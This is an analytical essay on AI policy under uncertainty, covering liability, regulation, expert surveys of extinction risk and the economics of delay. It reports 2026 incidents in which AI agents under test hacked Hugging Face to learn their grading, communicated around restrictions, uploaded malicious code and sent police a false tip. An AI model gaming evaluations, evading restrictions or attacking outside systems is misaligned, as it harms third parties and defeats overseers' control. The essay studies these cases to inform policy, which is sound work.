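In 2026, incidents during AI laboratories' own tests cast doubt on the claim that harm arises at deployment. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the most prominent case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

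These agents were still being evaluated, so a regulator who waited for a bank to adopt them would have had nothing to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim holds if any agent with internet access counts as deployed. This definition is reasonable because that access made the damage possible. But rules on deployment would then have to cover what developers do before release, which is much of what supporters of early regulation want.

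The incidents also complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system taking its instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did fail early, but the failure harmed another company. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major escapes by early September and objected to the word "rogue" because it obscures important issues, which surely include who gave the agents a way out.

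A lesser incident fits the normal-technology view better. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete, so nobody processed them, and nobody investigated the tip, which ended up as spam. Ordinary bureaucratic checks contained the damage, though a more capable agent might have got past them.

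On the economy, the evidence up to May 2026 favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. Growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. The writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary government action, agreed with them that AI had been slow to affect employment. But this is weak evidence about safety because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology.

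They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That has held so far, but only narrowly. In Ben Wilson's results for the forecasting platform Metaculus, which cover questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

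The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes very rapid progress, rejects much of this view. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow diffusion and the claim that people can control AI without first aligning it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". A government that followed their advice would therefore need a way to change course quickly. They recommend preparing for this, and they plan to turn their own tests of AI agents into an early warning system.

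### Harms that nobody foresees

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) starts from the same distinction between risk and uncertainty that supports the precautionary principle, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Howell argues that most AI regulation borrows from risk management, in which a company identifies what might go wrong and puts controls in place. This approach suits older software, whose designers aimed for precision. But generative models can produce endless variety and operate among people, who are also unpredictable, so rules cannot prevent harms that the people writing them had no way to foresee.

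Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns what AI systems do. Howell would regulate specific uses of AI and focus on remedying harm after it occurs, and sees insurance as a more promising tool than risk management.

Advocates of waiting for evidence mainly criticize the European Union. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) compares the EU's AI Act with the approval of medicines, in which a company tests a drug in laboratories and on supervised patients before selling it. The Act sorts AI applications by the risk officials anticipate and prescribes procedures for each class. Unlike a drug, which can be tested against a stated purpose, a general-purpose model may end up doing things nobody had in mind.

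This is a strong objection to relying on tests before release. Testers find the dangers they think to look for, and it is hard to imagine them thinking to check for false murder tips. But people have foreseen some of the harms that worry governments most, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, in some detail, even if they disagree about the odds. Howell's argument is not a reason to skip tests for those harms.

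Insurance is an odd way to deal with uncertainty about AI, because insurers base premiums on past claims and there are none for the gravest AI harms. An insurer might still offer cover, but it would probably guess at the premium and cap the payout, so the policy wouldn't fully cover the largest disasters.

Writing rules for specific uses is also hard. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share Howell's preference for regulating uses, warn that a category such as insurance or hiring can include both automated decisions about people and software that only reads scanned documents. A rule for the whole category would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Categories of use also don't cover an agent that escapes during a test.

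### Lawsuits in place of licences

Sacks made the case for liability in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development. Amodei wanted relief from antitrust law so that rival companies could coordinate. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports Sacks's answer: the companies were free to slow down by themselves, and should stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process that "supersedes product liability". (Sacks also accused them of wanting to form a cartel, which is a separate matter from whether liability works.)

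In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks described worry about AI as "becoming a panic". But he would accept narrow standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors had no ties to AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview.

Some people who otherwise have little in common with Sacks also support liability. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had just argued that AI companies should face lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges over unsafe products. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* harshly criticizes Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue, because big technology companies have long left other people to bear the costs of their products.

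Liability has an advantage over prior approval when nobody agrees on how dangerous AI models are. A regulator who approves models has to adopt some view of the danger. Under liability, each company stakes its own money on its own estimate, and it usually knows more about its model than any official does. A company that thinks the danger is negligible can release its model and pay damages if it is wrong.

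The usual proposal is strict liability, under which someone who causes harm must pay even if they were not careless. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions they took. Strict liability would spare victims from proving what a careful AI developer would have done, which would be difficult when the field has few settled standards. Kahn warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

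Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion. If a $10 billion safeguard would remove the danger, society should want the company to buy it, because it would prevent five times its cost in expected damage. But the shareholders would be better off without it. Stricter liability would not change this, since the company already loses everything in the bad case.

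As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a small harm that it can afford to compensate but that came close to being much larger. The company would then pay for some of the danger in advance. This would make the most difference in cases such as the false murder tip, because ordinary compensation for a tip that nobody investigated would be close to nothing, even if the incident revealed a serious failure of control. Courts would still have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, and those probabilities are disputed.

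Lawsuits also require someone to trace the harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually link a crash to a faulty product, with social media, whose effects researchers still dispute. Victims of a cyberattack by an unknown group using a modified open model would find it hard to sue.

Europe will soon show how strict liability for software works in practice. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026, the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless, but will have to show that the software was defective and caused the damage. Courts can presume a defect when the technical evidence is too complex to obtain.

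The directive is also narrow in ways that matter for severe harm. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A factory that loses a month's production to an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to rely on other laws. Developers can defend themselves by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. This defence is most likely to apply to Howell's unforeseeable harms, so victims might get nothing.

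The EU has kept the AI Act's advance requirements alongside liability, while Sacks wants liability instead of an approval process. Constantin is therefore only half right to present Europe as having already made the choice Sacks recommends.

### The lead over China

American rules might delay American AI companies by a year while Chinese companies reach the same capabilities and handle them no more carefully. The world would then face much the same danger, but from models outside American regulators' control. This fear has shaped policy in Washington, where Trump signed executive orders on AI in July 2025 at a summit called "Winning the AI Race".

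This argument becomes stronger as the lead shrinks. If the best models are only months ahead of those anyone can download, a rule that delays American companies by six months could erase their lead. That is a serious objection to one country halting or pacing development alone.

This argument is much weaker against rules that take little time to follow. A company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without delaying a model by months. Protecting model weights from theft may even preserve the lead, since a rival who steals them saves the cost of training. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy.

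The history of nuclear power gives some support to Jackson's view. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build power stations, because the costs of poor safety fell mainly on the country that ran them. Public backlash then severely limited the technology in many places. If AI accidents work the same way, a careless country would mostly hurt itself and might also lose the benefits of AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor limit the comparison to accidents and leave out military AI and cyberattacks on other countries. An engineered pandemic would also cross borders, so the comparison is least reassuring about the most severe harms.

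If caution in one country only moves the danger to another, the natural remedy is for both to be cautious. The United States and China have agreed on very little of this kind, though in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A channel for reporting AI incidents would be another modest step, and would not require either side to slow down. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack.

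### Who has to produce the evidence

Almost everyone in this debate says that policy should follow the evidence. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 18 other researchers, including Narayanan, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*. They argued that policy should be informed by evidence and should also speed up its production. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites their article in arguing that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should take on part of that work.

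The second half of their proposal matters because of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. If the only choices are to regulate on thin evidence or wait for more, both are gambles on how quickly the evidence will arrive. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, mentioned two ways to partly avoid this dilemma. A government or company can keep early restrictions light by setting up early warning systems that trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of danger appears. A government can also shift the burden of proof towards developers by requiring them to supply evidence of safety before releasing a model.

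Demands for evidence can also be a way to avoid action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, where appeals to "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation and protect industry. It also argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. People would then get the least protection from the dangers that are hardest to study, however serious those dangers were.

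The tobacco comparison works better for evidence that companies hold and outsiders cannot see than for loss of control of AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer, so people who demanded more proof were disputing a large body of research. No comparable research exists on loss of control of AI, so someone who asks for it may be sincere.

According to Kahn, Anthropic seems to have discovered its visa and police incidents only while combing through old logs, and it told the governments involved months after they happened. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other frontier companies to disclose any known incidents immediately and help the affected organisations repair the damage. Until then, a legislator waiting for evidence of such incidents would have depended on companies to search their own records and volunteer what they found.

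Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They set out 15 regulatory goals to serve this aim and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all adopt substantially more policies of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor also want "evidence-seeking policies" and treat better evidence as a goal in its own right. A legislature could adopt many of these measures without deciding which side is right about extinction.

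Licences and limits on pace remain in dispute because they restrict what companies may do as well as what they may hide. Incident reports could show whether agents are escaping more often and doing more damage. A legislature would still have to decide how many escapes, and how serious, would justify a licence. If it decides before the reports come in, both companies and their critics will find it harder to move the threshold afterwards.

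## How worried AI experts are, and on what evidence

A legislature that wants to set such a threshold will need to know how worried experts are. Surveys give very different answers, mostly because they reached different people and asked different questions. In one, the typical AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something close to it at 5%. In another, about 3% of researchers named that danger as their main worry about AI. People about to attend a 2026 summit on existential risk (the danger of extinction or an equally permanent disaster) typically put the chance at 25%.

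### Where the 5% comes from

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The answers are now dated, since they came before any of the models or incidents of 2026.

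The survey randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question about extinction, the first of which is the one that Kauk reanalysed:

| What respondents had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
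| Chance that AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The answers about inability to control AI are inconsistent with the others. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, because the first is one case of the second. Yet people asked the narrower question gave higher estimates on average, and with groups this large, chance would rarely produce such a gap between the means. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. Nobody saw more than one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency between groups means that researchers haven't measured this risk well.

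The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. The median, or middle answer, is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, as in the real survey. If the most worried researcher answered 95% instead, the median would stay at 5% but the mean would rise to about 24%. A campaigner can honestly quote either the median, which describes a typical researcher, or the mean, which describes the group's total worry.

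Nearly all respondents were also asked a more general question. They were to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 points among five outcomes for humanity. "Extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction given as the example, received a median of 5% but a mean of only 9%. Having to divide a fixed number of points may have kept the highest answers down. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

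### The quarrel over the survey

Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them, partly because some required respondents to assume that machines will surpass people at everything. That complaint is fair for the general question but does not apply to the three versions in the table, which contain no such assumption.

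Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. This is a more serious criticism, because a respondent with no particular mechanism in mind has little to base a number on. But supplying a mechanism might not have lowered the estimates. The version of the question about losing control came closest to supplying one, and it got the highest estimates.

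Other critics suspected that the survey had attracted worried people. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and increasingly focuses on dangers from AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out conferences devoted to AI ethics, and guessed that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

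AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods answers much of this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey, so unworried researchers can't have quit in large numbers when extinction came up. Some may have left earlier, as Dietterich did, but only about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none. As for Mitchell's guess about junior researchers, the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that seniority had little effect on the chance people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

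The best evidence against the suspicion that activists created the headline figure comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. For some of them, the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about extinction, and their median answer was also 5%. But people who had barely considered the question may have meant little more by 5% than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

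People who say 5% may not mean it. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who really believed in a one-in-a-million chance would have typed 0% or 1%. That seems right for most AI researchers, who work with probabilities. AI Impacts also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to a permanent loss of human power. It ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as still to come.

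### What researchers name without prompting

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. It included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and did not ask for probabilities. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers by hand and labelled 3.4% as being about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

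The UCL survey is larger than AI Impacts' but got responses from a smaller share of the people it approached. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those they had emailed, and accept that people who chose to reply may not be typical.

The low figure for existential risk is less striking because no worry attracted many people. It also overlaps with alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these categories to existential risk gives at most 12%, and less if some answers carried more than one label. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about control or alignment than about extinction by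 name. He also found that few of those who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant. A researcher thinking of faked election videos and one thinking of an engineered virus could both have been counted under "malicious use", though only the virus would be severe harm.

The UCL and AI Impacts results can both be true of the same person. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes extinction and a 95% chance that it floods the next election with lies. If asked to name one worry, this researcher might well choose the lies, because they are nearly certain and coming soon, while still putting the chance of extinction at 5%. The researcher might also want precautions against extinction, just as many homeowners worry more about the mortgage than about fire but still insure against fire.

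When the AI Impacts survey asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved, false information came top, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same pool of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology. Some of their other results support this, since 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But the question about respondents' main worry isn't enough to support that conclusion, because knowing a person's top worry doesn't tell us how likely they consider the others. They argue more convincingly that AI Impacts' question could only produce a number, and so hid the variety of researchers' concerns.

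### How much depends on who answers

In February 2026 the organisers of the summit on existential risk asked attendees beforehand how likely they thought human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

Those numbers reflect several kinds of selection. People who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of preventing it, the organisers chose whom to invite, and some attendees may have kept their answers private. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even more worry among the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean answer before it began was 50.5% on a question worded nearly the same as AI Impacts' question.

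Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, are at the other end. Grace and colleagues report the results of a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and several groups of specialists made forecasts about extinction from AI by 2100.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
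| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard event audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 40–60% |

Estimates of the risk of extinction alone should be lower than estimates that also include disempowerment, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold between the superforecasters and the Harvard audience.

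The summit's attendees selected themselves, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss them. Volcanologists are presumably more worried about volcanoes than other people are, and they have good reason to be. But a specialist's high estimate could come from years of study or from whatever drew that person to the subject, and a survey can't show which. Superforecasters have the opposite weakness, because they have proven their skill on other kinds of questions.

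The newest large study, by Saeri and colleagues, covers nearer and smaller disasters. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds, seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures. Their average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

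These figures are not comparable with the 5% for extinction. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and the figures are means, which the most worried experts pull upwards. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so as few as 34 people judged some of them. Some experts had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though one tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least about 800 million people.

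The experts also estimated what would happen if governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to about 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so each expert imagined a different package, and nobody estimated the effect of any particular rule. The lower figures are therefore weak evidence that sensible rules would nearly halve the danger.

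### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

One explanation for the disagreement is that unworried researchers haven't read the research on AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by asking 111 people, mostly academic machine-learning researchers, how well they knew four ideas from safety research and how far they agreed with statements about the danger. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

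One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which the detailed results contradict.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

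Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the data are too weak to establish this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation also doesn't show whether reading about AI safety makes people worried or worried people are more likely to read about it.

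The sample makes the correlation between familiarity with AI safety terms and worry about AI harder to interpret. About 9% of respondents worked in AI safety, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. People in that field know the terms and tend to be worried about AI. Because the correlation is small, they could account for much of it, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

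Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Respondents read one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Their views barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments would be enough to persuade sceptics. Reading a short text is not the same as knowing a field, and only 87 people reached this stage.

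Many respondents did not clearly belong to either camp. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be serious even if people often exaggerate it.

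### What the 2026 incidents add

All of these surveys came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Nobody has yet published a large survey of researchers' reactions. The incidents are evidence of how AI systems behaved rather than of what experts think.

Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but they did so, causing damage, in pursuit of a better score on their evaluation.

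*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reviews four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had still acted recklessly in pursuing their tasks and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Because Anthropic was assessing its own products, this reassuring finding in particular would be more credible if outsiders had checked it.

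The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and does not sell them. On 1 December it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), that both of these OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took over this network. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks cost a median of $168, so expense would deter almost nobody with access to such a model.

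The institute's test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore measures what the models can do without restraints, and an ordinary customer would find it harder to get them to do the same.

Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control were ability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and access. The institute's tests are strong evidence of ability in one field, hacking. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents add evidence that the other two conditions can be met, at least briefly and by accident. AI agents have now broken into at least one company without a person telling them to.

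The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. To cause it, a system would have to keep control while people tried to take it back, and then do far more damage than any break-in at a software company. The models in the institute's tests faced no defenders. The system's motive matters too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 82% of respondents thought that by 2043 at least some AI systems would probably find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which describes the Hugging Face attack well. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of the 11 listed traits that the typical respondent thought less likely than not, and cheating on a test is weak evidence of power-seeking.

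The incidents should change people's minds only to the extent that they are more likely if AI is on course to cause extinction than if it isn't. A badly configured test could let an agent loose in either case, so the ratio between the two likelihoods may not be large. Suppose, for illustration, that it is two to one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then doubles everyone's odds. A researcher who started at 5% should move to about 9.5%, a summit attendee at 25% to 40%, and a superforecaster at 0.38% to only about 0.76%, so they would still disagree widely after giving the same evidence the same weight.

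### What a spread of opinion can justify

Neither side of the argument about extinction has evidence comparable to that linking smoking to lung cancer. Field mentions Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, who puts it at effectively zero. Anyone that sure has to explain why so many informed people are badly wrong, and no experiment or body of past cases settles the matter. A government would be unwise to base its policy on certainty in either direction.

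Treating the median as a measurement would be almost as unwise. Averaging many guesses works well when people make independent errors about something they can observe, such as the weight of an ox at a fair. AI researchers can't observe the outcome, they read many of the same arguments, and they have never had a result to check their guesses against.

When Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10% and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This range is far narrower than the one among human researchers. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than a single model's answer.

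The surveys refute the claim that only outsiders and cranks worry about extinction. A government could still defend estimates of the risk from well under 1% to 25% or more, and whether the lower ones justify action depends on the downsides of that action.

Researchers agree more about some responses than about the odds. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 17% of Field's respondents thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The 2023 respondents were far more divided about pace. Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 38% chose faster and 27% chose no change. A minister could cite expert opinion to support more safety research, but not to support slowing AI down or speeding it up.

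## Whether caution pays when the odds are disputed

People who disagree about the odds of a disaster can still agree on a rule, because a rule is worth having whenever the chance of disaster is above a certain level. Let C be the cost of the rule, L the loss if the disaster happens, and r the share of the danger that the rule removes. If the disaster has probability p, the expected loss without the rule is p × L. The rule cuts the probability to p × (1 − r), which saves p × r × L on average. The saving exceeds the cost whenever p is above

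p* = C / (r × L)

This threshold is the break-even probability. C has to include what companies spend on compliance and everything people give up, such as getting a medicine sooner.

Suppose a hypothetical disaster would cost $300 billion, and a rule that costs $1 billion would remove 20% of the danger. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above about 1.7%. A legislator who puts that probability at 5% and another who puts it at 25% should both vote for the rule, despite their fivefold disagreement, while a third who puts it at 0.4% should vote against it.

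If the rule removes only 1% of the danger, perhaps because attackers can download a similar model from abroad, the break-even probability rises to about 33%, and all three legislators should vote against it. If it removes less than a third of 1%, it isn't worth $1 billion even when the disaster is certain. Disputes about whether a rule works therefore matter as much as disputes about the danger, and someone who is very worried about AI can still be right to oppose a particular AI law.

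The legislators still have to estimate the formula's inputs. If they know only that the rule would cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and remove between 5% and 40% of the danger, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.4% to 13%. But they would know that a better estimate of the rule's effect could settle their vote, while another survey about the danger might not.

### What a year's delay can buy

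A government can often wait and decide later, an option the break-even formula leaves out. Suppose a company wants to release a new model. The payoffs below are invented, and the averages assume a 5% chance that the model is harmful.

| Choice | If the model is safe | If it is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 110 | −400 | 84.5 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, release only if safe | 100 | 0 | 95 |
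| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 100 | −400 | 75 |

Waiting a year loses 10 if the model is safe, because people go without it. Waiting is still the better choice if the year reveals whether the model is safe and the chance of harm is above about 2.4%. Even someone who is almost 98% sure that the model is safe should therefore be roughly indifferent.

If people learn nothing during the year, waiting is worse than releasing now. The difference between 95 and 75 is the option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. All of it comes from what people learn or repair during the year. Hospitals might patch their software, or the company might fix the fault and release a safe version, and either would make waiting better than it is in the table.

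A delay for testing can be worthwhile even if the tests are imperfect. At a 5% chance of harm, waiting a year is the better choice if the tests catch at least about 48% of harmful models and never flag a safe one. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say who will test what, and how likely they are to find a problem.

Being able to undo a release also matters. If the company could withdraw a harmful model quickly enough to limit the loss to 50, releasing now would average 102 and be better than waiting. This favours releasing a model first through a service the company controls rather than publishing the weights immediately, since nobody can recall published weights.

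The table leaves out how a long government delay affects investment. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. A government that delays without saying what would end the delay may also discourage useful work.

### When uncertainty calls for more caution

This kind of option value entered economics through a problem about wilderness. A government can develop a wild valley now or later, but it can't turn a developed valley back into wilderness. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that if people may later learn how much they value the valley, an efficient policy will generally restrict development somewhat. Like the example of the model release, this result holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk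 and cares only about averages.

According to the OECD, this extra value exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to learn. It adds that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible. If a licensing law drives a laboratory abroad, repealing the law may not bring the laboratory back. Irreversibility is then an argument against the law as well as against the technology, and a reason to favour rules that a legislature can easily undo, such as a reporting duty with an expiry date.

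Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked in 2000 whether more scientific uncertainty should make a society more careful today. According to the summary in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), they found that greater uncertainty favours tighter early limits where today's actions can irreversibly raise tomorrow's danger and people expect to learn more, because such limits leave more room to choose later. But when they studied a harmful substance that builds up as people consume, this result was guaranteed only if people's "prudence" was at least twice their aversion to risk. Risk aversion is how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence is how much more they set aside when the future becomes riskier.

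That condition is more demanding than it sounds. Economists often describe preferences with a formula in which one number, γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The condition holds under this formula only if γ is 1 or less, and many economists think γ is higher. The guarantee can fail because people who expect to learn more can also expect to respond better later, which is a reason to give up less now. Uncertainty is therefore a sound reason for caution when a step is irreversible, but not in every case.

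### Why a faster technology might call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, include learning and irreversibility in a model of AI. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that these harm learning.

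Nobody in the model knows at first whether the technology is disastrous, but each year without a disaster makes that slightly less likely. In the numerical example, the initial chance that it is disastrous is 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, then extend it to the others at an increasing pace.

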